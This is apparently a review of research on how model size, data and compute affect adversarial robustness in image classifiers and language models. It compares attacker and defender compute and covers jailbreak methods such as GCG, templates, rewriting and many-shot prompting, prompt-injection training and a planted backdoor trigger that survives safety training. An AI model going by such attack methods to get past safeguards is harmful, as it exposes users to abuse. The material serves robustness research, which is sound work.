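Larger models tend to train on more data, so these two figures partly measure the same thing. When the team fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in size accounted for 12.5 points and a tenfold increase in data for only 0.5. The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures and failed on 10.3% of attacked ones. Two SigLIP models of roughly similar size were almost as robust, but they had trained on about 155 times as many pictures.

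These results are hard to compare with those on CIFAR-10 because the tests differ. Zimmerli and colleagues randomly changed colors and brightness, laid geometric patterns over pictures, manipulated objects, and used existing collections of corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. They set no limit on the size of the changes, so some were far more visible than anything the 8/255 limit allows. But none of the tests used a model's gradients to find the most damaging change, so the results reflect how well models handle unusual pictures more than how they perform in the worst case.

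An optimized attack can give a very different result. OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, correctly labels 76.6% of ordinary pictures on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that under an optimized attack with a limit of 4/255, the model's accuracy is 0% on ImageNet and on all 14 other collections tested. Zimmerli and colleagues' 36 models included a close relative of this model with 428 million parameters, and their formula gives an attack success rate of about 26% for a model of that size.

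A large model without adversarial training can cope fairly well with distorted pictures and still have no resistance to an attacker who can compute its gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. Until someone runs such attacks on the same models, the trend they report is evidence only that scale improves average-case performance on difficult pictures.

The team also ran a small test of defensive training, retraining a ResNet-50 network on pictures covered with geometric patterns. The network learned to cope with patterns of new shapes, sizes and orientations, but not new colors. Similarly, training KataGo against one version of the ring attack gave it limited protection against the next.

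### Adversarial training on a billion pictures

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and nearly all the data in the scaling experiments came from generators that imitate the same 50,000 real images. Web-scale collections of real photographs are far more varied. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used them to adversarially train a vision transformer with a billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest earlier adversarially trained model. They also increased the number of distinct training images from about a million to more than a billion.

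Ordinary adversarial training would have taken too much compute at this size, so the team split it into two stages. For the billion-parameter model, the first and longest stage used shrunken images and two-step attacks. A much shorter second stage used full-size images and three-step attacks. In a trial on a smaller model, shrinking the images cut the compute by about three quarters and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, the smaller model reached just 39.3%.

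The billion-parameter model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet against attacks that could change each color value by at most 4/255 of its full range, 11.4 points above the previous record. On unaltered pictures it scored 83.9%. It also beat earlier models by 13 to 14 points on attacks limited by the total change to a picture, although it had not trained against them.

An exponent of 0.01 cannot account for a gain this large. By that formula, going from 59.6% to 71.0% would take about 40 million times the compute. The team used five times the parameters and a thousand times the pictures, which would multiply compute by only 5,000 even if training had gone through each collection the same number of times. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a general law of adversarial training. But the team increased model size, data and training length together and also changed the training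 method, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from compute. The variety of the pictures may have mattered more. The limit was also half as large as on CIFAR-10, so the two sets of accuracy figures cannot be compared directly.

*Double Visual Defense* applied the same idea to vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Earlier defenses adapted an ordinary CLIP model with a short period of adversarial training on ImageNet. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead used adversarial training from the start, on about a billion captioned pictures. The table compares their model with ordinary CLIP and with TeCoA, the earlier defense that did best on ImageNet. All the attacks were limited to changes of at most 4/255.

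| Model | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, under attack | Car models, under attack | Satellite pictures, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues' model | 74.8% | 60.0% | 88.0% | 5.0% |

The earlier defense did reasonably well on ImageNet but gave little protection on the pictures of cars. The new model did well on both and lost little accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the short training on ImageNet made earlier models too specialized. Their own model still failed on satellite pictures. Its accuracy was low even on unaltered ones, at 37.8%, and robustness apparently cannot make up for that. The new model was larger than its competitors and trained on different data, so the timing of the adversarial training may explain only part of its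 advantage.

The team then connected their model to a language model and continued adversarial training while teaching the combined system to answer questions about pictures. On one standard test, with changes of up to 8/255, it answered 52.4% of questions correctly, compared with 41.1% without this second round and 0% for the ordinary version. Training failed completely when the team tried the second round on a system built on ordinary CLIP, so in this case, at least, robustness was hard to add late.

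In another test, the attacker altered a picture to make the system produce an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With changes limited to 4/255, the attack worked every time on the ordinary system and never on the defended ones. At 16/255, it worked 3.3% of the time on the new system and 26.7 to 65% of the time on systems built on the earlier defenses. Someone who can also write the system's instructions could attack through text, but Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only attacks through the picture and left text attacks to future research.

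## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from added compute in language models

The scaling laws for image classifiers describe what happens when the defender adds compute and the standard attack stays the same. Attackers can add compute too, so it matters which side gains more from it. For language models, most of the evidence comes from one project at FAR.AI. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, and the final conference paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe and colleagues, 2025), changed some of the earlier conclusions. Howe and colleagues found that attackers gained more from added compute than defenders did in all the models they studied, but they suggest that larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

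### Why the experiments used classifiers

The team mostly tested language models that they had retrained to choose between two labels. In Pythia models, they replaced the final next-token prediction layer with one that outputs a label. The resulting classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

In six classification tasks, the models had to recognize spam, judge whether a film review was positive, check whether two passwords matched, compare the lengths of two words, pick the more helpful of two conversations, and pick the more harmless of two conversations. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests.

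Attacks on classifiers are easier to score than attacks on chatbots, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, while somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's reply helped the attacker. An attacker can also easily alter a classifier's input without changing the right answer, since a spam email with ten strange tokens at the end is still spam. Classifiers also matter in practice because companies use them to filter what chatbots receive and produce.

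The team used three methods to find the tokens to add. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a much stronger attack than RandomToken, uses the model's gradients to improve a string step by step. BEAST builds its string one token at a time, using tokens sampled from a language model.

### Size without safety training

In models without any defense, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% for the smallest Pythia models to under 20% for the largest. On spam, it rose with size across a fiftyfold range of model sizes, and on word length it did not change.

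Some of this irregularity is due to chance. Pythia's developers trained each size only once, so Howe and colleagues could not compare several independently trained models of the same size. Instead, they started from copies of each model saved at slightly different points near the end of pretraining and varied the random starting values of the new last layer. These small changes sometimes affected robustness more than a tenfold change in size did. Their explanation is that training can lead to many solutions that work about equally well on ordinary text, that only some of these hold up under attack, and that size has little influence on which one results.

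Other comparisons of model sizes have the same weakness. JailBound, for example, tested only one model of each size in a family, so some of the peaks among mid-sized models could be due to chance variation in training.

### Size with safety training

Results on the refusal task were much more consistent. The developer of the Qwen2.5 chat models had already given them safety training, and the larger models refused more harmful requests both before and after a GCG attack. This suggests that size helps when a model has learned what it should resist. But the result covers only one model family and one task, and the developer may not have trained every size in the same way.

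An older experiment found a similar contrast. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people to make chatbots behave badly and collected 38,961 attempts. The chatbots had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and there were four versions of each size:

- a plain language model;
- a model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
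- a model that wrote 16 replies and offered only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to earn high ratings from the scoring model.

The attackers did not know which version they were attacking. The models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, judging by how harmful their replies were, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. The version that filtered its own replies was the hardest to attack at any size, though often because it gave evasive answers.

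The trend is weaker evidence than it appears. A scoring model measured harmfulness, and the reinforcement-learning versions had been trained to do well on that kind of score. Larger chatbots were also trained with larger scoring models, so their training signal may have been better. When the attackers rated their own success, Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size for any version.

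### What an attacker gets for more compute

Attacks improved smoothly as the attacker spent more. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a formula that can be written as

p / (1 − p) = B · C^a

where p is the attack success rate, C is attack compute, and B and a are constants fitted for each model. The left side is the odds of success. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 10^a, so if a were 0.5, they would rise 3.2 times. That would take a success rate of 1% to about 3%, and a rate of 50% to 76%.

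The larger *a* is, the more the attacker gains from extra compute. For GCG against Pythia, *a* was generally smaller for larger models on four of the six tasks, and model size made little difference on the other two, the password and word-length tasks. With BEAST on the spam task, however, extra compute helped the attacker more against larger models.

### The adversarial training loop

The defender used its compute for adversarial training. In each round, up to 800 of the 1,000 training examples came from the growing pool of attacks. The selection favored recent attacks and those the model handled worst. The remaining examples were ordinary text, which helped the model keep its original skill.

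Howe and colleagues also strengthened the training attacks, from 8 steps of GCG in the early rounds to 64 by the end. Otherwise the attacks would soon have almost stopped working, leaving the model little to learn from. Each round takes more compute on a larger model, so they trained the smallest Pythia model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which kept the total compute roughly similar.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or improved after training against GCG, whereas robust image classifiers lose some accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training also improved robustness with far less compute than increasing model size did. In the 2024 experiments, a small model with adversarial training was more robust than a large one without it.

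### Fewer examples, more compute

Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each example took more to process.

Canale's reanalysis puts numbers on both effects. On spam, Canale finds that the number of training examples needed to push GCG's success rate below 10% falls as model size to the power −0.42. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 38% as many examples. Each one takes ten times the compute, so the total is about 3.8 times as much, close to the fourfold increase that Canale gets by fitting compute directly. Three other tasks gave somewhat lower exponents for compute:

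| Task | Exponent for defense compute (95% interval) | Compute needed by a model ten times as large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times |
| Word length | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 3.1 times |
| Password match | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 2.5 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 2.2 times |

The true exponents may be higher, because small models trained for more rounds against attacks that grew stronger more slowly. This probably inflated the compute small models needed and made large models seem to need little by comparison. The four smallest models all trained on the same schedule, but their exponent on spam is too uncertain to show whether the true exponents are higher, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

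Which kind of efficiency matters depends on whether the defender is short of attack examples or compute. If people have to write the attacks, examples are scarce, and Howe and colleagues call a large model's advantage in this case "profound". If a program can generate attacks easily, compute is the limit and a smaller model may be the better choice. In the 2024 experiments, eight rounds of adversarial training on a model with 17.6 million parameters gave better robustness than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and used slightly less compute. But smaller models seemed to level off at a lower robustness, so the smaller model could not keep this advantage indefinitely.

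### Which new attacks the defense could withstand

A defender rarely knows exactly what attack is coming, so the team also tried attacks that differed from those used in training.

Training against at most 64 steps of GCG carried over well to a stronger, 128-step version of the attack, making models of every size more resistant to it.

In a harder test, Howe and colleagues inserted the added tokens about nine tenths of the way through the text. In training, these tokens had always come at the end, so a model might simply have learned to ignore the ending. Larger models kept improving against the moved attack as their training went on, but some of the smallest stopped improving, and one got worse on film reviews. The difficulty of the task mattered too. The smallest Qwen2.5 model coped with the moved attack when detecting spam but not when choosing the more harmless conversation.

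Changing the attack method gave the worst results, and the team's conclusions about it changed after the first version of the study. In that version, the team trained models only against RandomToken, then attacked them with 10 steps of GCG. Attacks on models with more than 100 million parameters succeeded less than 25% of the time after four rounds, while attacks on smaller models still succeeded about 70% of the time after ten. The team suggested that this ability to generalize might emerge with size, and that still larger models might generalize further.

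Later experiments used 128 steps of GCG, and most of the protection disappeared. Only one model on two tasks got the attack success rate below 50%, and small models now benefited more than large ones. Canale reports that in the released data, no model of any size trained against RandomToken reached the 10% target against GCG. A weak test therefore probably explains some of the apparent effect of size in the first version. Random strings are also much easier to resist than optimized ones, so Howe and colleagues could not tell whether the defense failed because GCG was a different kind of attack or just a stronger one.

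### Comparing the two sides

When the team plotted attack compute against defense compute on logarithmic axes, the results formed roughly straight lines, which correspond to the formula

A = k · D^s

where D is the compute spent on adversarial training, A is the compute needed to attack one input, k is a constant for each model, and s is the slope of the line. Dividing both sides by D gives the attacker's cost as a fraction of the defender's:

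A / D = k · D^(s − 1)

If s is below 1, this fraction shrinks as D grows, and the attacker can keep up with a proportionally smaller increase in compute. If s is 0.5, for example, a defender who uses 100 times as much compute only makes attacks require 10 times as much. Making attacks require 100 times as much would take 10,000 times the defense compute. A developer who had been using 0.1% of pretraining compute on adversarial training would then need ten times as much compute as pretraining the model took.

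The final paper reports that attacks outpaced adversarial training for all the models studied. The size of the gap varies with the task. An intermediate version measured the compute attacks needed to reach a 5% success rate instead of 2%. It found slopes below 1 on film reviews. On spam, the slopes were close to 1 for smaller models and possibly lower for larger ones.

A defense that needs less compute than adversarial training might change the balance. For example, a filter could block any input that contains a very improbable sequence of words. Howe and colleagues tested this idea on 21 texts attacked with BEAST. The attack raised the peak improbability in only two of them, and ordinary texts varied so much that any cutoff would either miss many attacks or block many harmless messages. They concluded that such a filter might help alongside other defenses but was not practical on its own.

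### Whether larger models could favor the defender

The slope s describes what happens when a developer keeps training one model, while the constant k changes with model size. In the team's plots, the lines for larger models tend to sit higher, so an attack takes more compute after the same amount of adversarial training. This holds even when the plots show both attack and adversarial training compute as shares of pretraining compute, which adjusts for the extra compute needed to run a larger model.

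This upward shift is the reason for the suggestion that defenders might win in the long run. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times as large and uses the same share of its compute for adversarial training. The defense then takes ten times as much compute, and so does each step of an attack. If the attacker needs the same number of steps as before, neither side has gained. If the attacker needs twice as many, the attack takes 20 times as much compute and the defender has gained, even though s is below 1 for each model separately.

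Canale's figures for spam support the same conclusion. On a model ten times as large, the defender needs about four times as much compute to keep the success rate of a 128-step attack below 10%, while the attacker needs ten times as much to run the same 128 steps.

Whether this can continue depends on where the larger models' advantage comes from. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes within a family improved at similar rates during adversarial training, so the larger ones kept their initial lead but did not widen it.

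A model can need fewer training examples than another without learning any faster. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time on a small model and 50% of the time on a large one, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. If each round of training halves the odds for both models, the small model needs a little over six rounds to bring the success rate down to 10%, and the large one a little over three. The large model needs about half as many examples only because attacks succeeded less often on it before training.

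For the long-run projection to hold, each new generation of larger models would need a bigger head start than the last. That looks doubtful from the tests without safety training, where larger models had a clear head start on film reviews, none on word length, and a disadvantage on spam over much of the size range. Some of the head start may come from the first round of adversarial training, which seemed to help larger models more, but that extra benefit would also have to keep growing. If the head start stopped growing, the compute needed for attack and defense would rise together with model size. A slope below 1 would then still favor the attacker whenever the defender trained a model for longer to make it more robust.

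The team's wording about adversarial training became more cautious over time. In the first version, they said that larger models gained robustness faster and ended up more robust. In the intermediate version, they described the rate of improvement as similar across sizes. They judged attackers and defenders to be roughly even on some tasks and sizes, with attackers ahead on the others, and expected that reliable protection would need breakthroughs in defense. The possible long-run advantage for defenders is extrapolated from the same kind of small classifiers, and no model in the study had reached it.

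### A cost paid once and a cost paid for each attack

The formula compares the compute for adversarial training, which a defender does once to protect every copy of the model on every input, with the compute for attacking a single input. An attacker with a 2% chance of success would need about 50 times that attack compute, on average, to succeed once.

Attacking one email can take far less compute than defending the model. Each step of GCG tested 128 possible changes. By a rough calculation from the experiment's settings, 128 steps on a 300-token email would use about 0.0006% of the model's pretraining compute. According to Canale, the adversarial training needed to keep such an attack's success rate on spam below 10% used about 0.03% of pretraining compute for the largest model in the reanalysis, with 2.6 billion parameters, and 0.3% for the smallest. The defense therefore used about as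 much compute as attacking 50 emails on the largest model or 500 on the smallest.

That trade would be worthwhile for an email provider that faces millions of spam messages, since the spammers together would have to use far more compute than the provider did. It would be a poor one for a company protecting a single secret, because the attacker can stop after one success. The comparison also changes if one string of tokens works on many inputs, as universal jailbreaks do. The attacker then also runs the search only once, and the defender loses the advantage of spreading its compute over many attacks.

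Slopes also don't show what an attack costs to begin with. Howe and colleagues point out that the effect of making an attack 100 times as expensive depends on its original cost. Going from one cent to a dollar stops hardly anyone, but a $10,000 attack would now cost a million dollars, and at some price an attacker would do better to train a model without safeguards.

### Evidence from other models

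Canale's study checks the calculations behind these results but uses the same training runs, so it is not an independent replication. Other experiments used different models and attacks, but most did not compare attackers' compute with defenders' compute.

Reward models, which score the replies of other language models during training, are similar to the classifiers in the FAR.AI study. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three of them, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, that had apparently received no adversarial training. An attack that inserted sentences into the text worked better as model size increased, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust across all the attacks. This agrees with the finding that size alone is not a reliable defense, and extends it to models that are very good at their task.

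*Risk Under Pressure* measured the compute needed to break Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The largest model, 14 times the size of the smallest, took about 20 times as much compute to break with one kind of attack and 2.8 times as much with another. Larger models were harder to break with both attacks, but the compute needed grew faster than model size only with the first. The paper also finds, as the FAR.AI team did, that more attack compute reliably improves attacks.

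*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found no statistically significant link between size and robustness. The correlation was fairly strong, with an absolute value of 0.64, but with so few models, one at least that strong would arise by chance 12% of the time if there were no link. The most vulnerable model was Llama-3.1-8B under one method of judging replies and Mistral-7B under another. The FAR.AI team avoided these kinds of problems by using classifiers.

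A model's size can also help the attacker directly. In work that Canale reviews, attackers filled a prompt with many examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and larger models needed fewer examples before they complied too. The attack relies on a model's ability to pick up a pattern from a prompt, and larger models are generally better at this.

There may also be limits to extrapolating from Pythia. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that performance on security tasks peaks at an intermediate size, both in Pythia and in other language models. It attributes this to larger models getting better at internally correcting odd inputs, which makes it harder for them to distinguish normal from suspicious text. Recognizing suspicious inputs is different from resisting an optimized attack, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a trend among small models will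 continue in the same direction at larger sizes.

In a second study, Canale retrained Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, the largest in this group of experiments, to correct several kinds of bad behavior. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size, while for answers that expressed risky goals, such as seeking power, it grew as size to the power 0.48. Both results resemble those for adversarial training, although nobody was attacking these models. Canale also planted a hidden behavior, set off by a secret trigger, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. A defender who knew the trigger could remove the behavior with 128 to 256 training examples, but when the defender did not know it, the behavior survived safety training in four of the five model sizes.

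## How the trend depends on the attacker and on how effort is counted

Whether a larger model looks harder to attack can depend on how the experimenter counts the attacker's effort. Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes, before any adversarial training, took similar numbers of attack steps to break. But breaking the larger classifiers always took more arithmetic operations, because each step against a larger model requires more computation. Larger Pythia models took more steps as well as more operations, so they were harder to break by either count.

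### The same models under three attacks

Most tests of chatbots report the attack success rate within a fixed number of attempts. With a limit of ten, a success on the first attempt counts the same as a success on the tenth. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues therefore counted the operations each attack used. They attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, allowing up to ten steps for each. After every step, a judge model with 8 billion parameters classified the reply as harmful or not, and the attack stopped at the first harmful reply.

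The team used three kinds of attack: GCG, the gradient-guided attack from the FAR.AI experiments; ready-made templates; and a method in which another language model rewrites the request after each refusal. The table shows the average compute used per request, in trillions of operations, by the time half the requests had succeeded, and the success rate after ten steps.

| Attack | Compute for 50% success (0.5B, 3B, 7B) | Success after ten steps (0.5B, 3B, 7B) |
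| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-guided (GCG) | 20.0, 173.7, 399.7 | 99%, 81%, 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5, 33.9, 38.9 | 99%, 97%, 97% |
| Templates | 8.2, 13.4, 22.8 | 99%, 98%, 94% |

GCG takes 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while templates take only 2.8 times as much. A researcher would therefore conclude that size protects a model well if they tested only GCG, but that it hardly helps if they tested only templates. A second benchmark, JailbreakBench, gave almost the same ratios (19.8 and 2.7), though it shares some requests with HarmBench.

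Against the largest model, templates gave about 18 times as much success per operation as GCG, so the model's resistance to GCG would matter little to an attacker who could use templates instead.

### Resistance and running costs

Much of the 20-fold rise comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model. By the paper's count, the largest model is 15 times the size of the smallest, slightly more than the rounded sizes in the models' names suggest. An attack with the same number of steps would therefore take about 15 times as many operations on the largest model. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 (20 divided by 15) for any real increase in resistance.

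That factor is a rough estimate. The paper's cost formula puts one GCG step at roughly 10 to 16 trillion operations against the smallest model and 150 to 220 trillion against the largest. The totals in the table therefore equal one or two steps for the smallest model and two or three for the largest. With so few steps, a small difference in how quickly the attacks succeed could change the factor a lot.

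The success rate after ten steps is better evidence of resistance, because every model faced the same limit and the compute needed to run each model does not affect it. GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, so the largest model resisted it better. But each attack began with the harmful request itself, and a model that would have answered it without an attack counted as broken on the first step. Howe and colleagues excluded such cases from their own tests. Small models refuse fewer plainly worded requests, so some of their apparent weakness to attack is a failure to refuse those requests.

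The 2.8-fold figure for templates has a different problem. The totals include the judge, which uses about the same compute whatever the size of the target. A 250-token reply from the smallest model takes about 0.25 trillion operations, so even ten replies would account for only 2.5 of the 8.2 trillion in the table. Most of the rest must come from the judge. The exact split can't be calculated, because the judge's stated input length of about 2,000 tokens would alone imply 32 trillion operations per check, more than the reported total.

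If we counted only the target's operations, the compute for templates would rise about 15-fold even if the attack needed the same number of attempts on both models. Compute therefore rises 20-fold for GCG but 2.8-fold for templates largely because the target does most of the computing in GCG, while the judge does most of it in the template attack. Success rates don't depend on how compute is counted, and by that measure size still helped more against GCG than against templates.

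The compute needed to run a model also protects it only if the attacker has to run it. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and then tried them on Qwen3-8B, which is about 16 times as large. This avoided nearly all the compute of running the larger model, but the attacks succeeded on only 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate soon levelled off, so searching longer on the small model would probably not have helped much.

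### Models of the same size with different training

Comparing models of one size removes most of the difference in running costs. Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The versions in this experiment all have 8 billion parameters:

- the base model has only learned to predict text;
- the next version has also learned to imitate example answers;
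- a third has learned from pairs of better and worse answers;
- the final version has also practised tasks whose answers a program can check.

The team also tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional reinforcement learning for safety. The table gives success rates after ten steps, and the last column gives the compute, in trillions of operations, that templates needed to reach 50% success.

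| Model | GCG | Rewriting | Templates | Compute for templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3, base model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after paired answers | 52% | 75% | 67% | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 54% | 79% | 90% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 24.5 |

Training on example answers made Tulu 3 much harder to attack, but the later training stages undid part of the gain. The templates' success rate rose from 50% on the second version to 90% on the final one, whereas a 15-fold increase in the size of Qwen2.5 changed it by only five points. This strongly supports the view that training matters more than size, at least against templates.

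Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the paired answers included too few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers may have made the model less likely to refuse. They did not test either explanation.

The extra safety training for Qwen3-4B gave useful protection against rewriting and hardly any against templates, and it made GCG almost twice as successful. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between training and attack, since the model was trained to resist attacks in natural language and GCG produces very different strings. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. On JailbreakBench, GCG's success rate also rose after the training, from 28% to 63%.

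Even for one attack, which of the two Qwen3 models resists better depends on how much compute the attacker uses. When another model rewrote the requests, the ordinary version resisted better at low compute and the safety-trained version at high compute. Resistance also varies by subject. Against the safety-trained model, templates needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success on harassment as on cybercrime, so an average across subjects can hide one with little protection.

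### Dividing by pretraining compute

Howe and colleagues use a different method to remove running costs. They divide the compute for an attack by the compute that went into pretraining the target. The method relies on two standard approximations for a model with N parameters. Processing a query of L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and pretraining on D tokens takes about 6ND. The ratio is

2NL / 6ND = L / (3D)

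Because N cancels out, an attack that uses q queries of the same length takes a fraction qL/(3D) of pretraining compute, whatever the size of the model. GCG also needs backward passes to compute gradients, but their compute is proportional to N too, so they change only the constant.

All Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a 300-token query takes 300 / (9 × 10¹¹), or about 3 parts in ten billion, of any model's pretraining compute. So if breaking one Pythia model takes a larger share of its pretraining compute than breaking another, the attack must have needed more steps or longer texts. The researchers' software had sometimes undercounted operations for the largest model, so they rescaled its figures until the same number of steps took the same share of pretraining compute as in the other models.

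The method works less well for Qwen2.5, because its models probably trained on different amounts of data. Based on what the developer disclosed about the previous generation, Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion. By those estimates, an identical attack uses a share of pretraining compute 1.7 times as large on the larger models, so they would look somewhat harder to break even if the attack succeeded after the same number of steps.

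In practice, developers often train larger models on more data. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times as large and also trains it on ten times as many tokens. Pretraining compute then rises a hundredfold, but the compute for a given attack rises only tenfold. If the new model gives in after the same number of queries as the old one, the three measures give three different answers:

| Measure | Change in the attacker's effort | What the measure is good for |
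| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of queries | None | Testing whether the model resists an attack for longer, and judging attackers who risk detection with every query |
| Operations | Ten times as much | Estimating the attacker's computing costs and comparing different kinds of attack |
| Share of pretraining compute | One tenth as much | Testing whether security keeps pace with the developer's investment |

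Counting steps can mislead when the attacks differ. A GCG step tests 128 possible changes to the text, while a template attack requires a single reply. Counting operations puts both on one scale, but it leaves out delays, hardware limits and human labor.

Any of these measures can also mix the effort of finding an attack with the effort of using it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for testing language models, records the two separately. GCG uses most of its compute to find a string, while an attacker who makes random changes to a request searches very little but has to sample many replies.

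The defender's effort can also look larger or smaller depending on what it is compared with. Canale points out that defense takes a smaller share of the defender's budget as models grow only if the budget grows faster than the compute needed for defense. If the budget grew only with the square root of model size, a model ten times as large would have 3.2 times the budget but need about four times the compute for adversarial training on spam. The defense would then take a share of the budget about 26% larger than before.

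### How the number of attempts changes a ranking

Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Random changes to the letters of a request succeeded less often at first than ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write attack strings, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

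The order can reverse because some requests are much easier to get answered than others, and the spread differs between attacks. Feng and colleagues describe it with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts n, the success rate is then approximately

success rate = 1 − c · n^(−α)

where c and α are constants for a particular attack, target and judge. The term c · n^(−α) is the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded. If α is 0.4, halving that share takes 5.7 times as many attempts, and if α is 1, it takes only twice as many. A small α means that the attack has almost no chance on many of the requests, so repeating it does little good.

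Using 100 attempts per request, the team predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method that extrapolated from each request's observed success rate was off by 12 points. A developer could therefore estimate the risk from a persistent attacker without making every attempt. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent.

Researchers can instead measure how many attempts an attack needs to reach a set success rate, which is often more informative when nearly every attack eventually works. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the random changes took 484 attempts per request to reach 95% success, while Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to attack, took 320. After 1,000 attempts, both had succeeded on about 98% of requests, so they look almost equally effective by final success rate.

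### Fixed attackers

The best evidence that more capable models are harder to attack comes from tests in which the attacker does not change. If someone tries the same templates on each new generation of models, any improvement in the models lowers the success rate. The forecast that human attackers will become less effective also assumes that their ability stays the same.

This comparison is realistic for people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it is a poor guide to a model's worst-case performance, because an attack may suit one model better than another. ADV-LLM was trained on Llama-3-8B. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on every request against the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, but on 75% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on about 99% against Llama-3.1-8B and almost 100% against GPT-4.1-mini. A test with ADV-LLM alone would have made GPT-4.1-mini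 look much more robust than it was.

### Adaptive attackers

Tests with adaptive attackers suggest that ability does not make a system robust. Adversaries retrained against defended versions of KataGo kept finding ways to win, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat most of twelve published defenses for language models.

A simple change of tactics can remove the advantage of size. Larger Pythia classifiers kept most of their resistance when Howe and colleagues moved the added text slightly away from the end of an email, but no model of any size resisted reliably when they moved it to the beginning. They ran the second test only once per model because it took so much compute. Still, it shows how a trend with size can depend on the attacker not knowing how the defender trained.

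A weak search can have the same effect as a fixed attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested adversarial training on a document retrieval model. The training seemed to reduce attack success much more when the attacker had a small search budget than when it could try up to 16 times as many variations.

But success by a well-funded adaptive attacker shows only that a weakness exists, not how much effort it takes to exploit. One model might take a hundred times as much compute to break as another, yet both would fail a test that records only whether an attack eventually works. That difference would matter to anyone facing attackers with limited budgets. *Risk Under Pressure* has the opposite limitation, since it measures compute carefully but uses attacks that were not designed to get around any particular defense.

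### Attackers who improve with the target

Attackers can also become more capable as models do. If both improve equally, Panfilov and colleagues' curve predicts no change in attack success, so the outcome depends more on how each side trains and how much compute it uses. This supports the view that training decides robustness, but it does not necessarily favor the defender. In the FAR.AI experiments, attackers gained more than defenders when both added compute at a given model size.

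*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker to carry out prompt injection against a varied group of models while those models learned to resist it. The training rewarded the attacker for causing a real failure and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks, which gave the defenders harder material to train on. The training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

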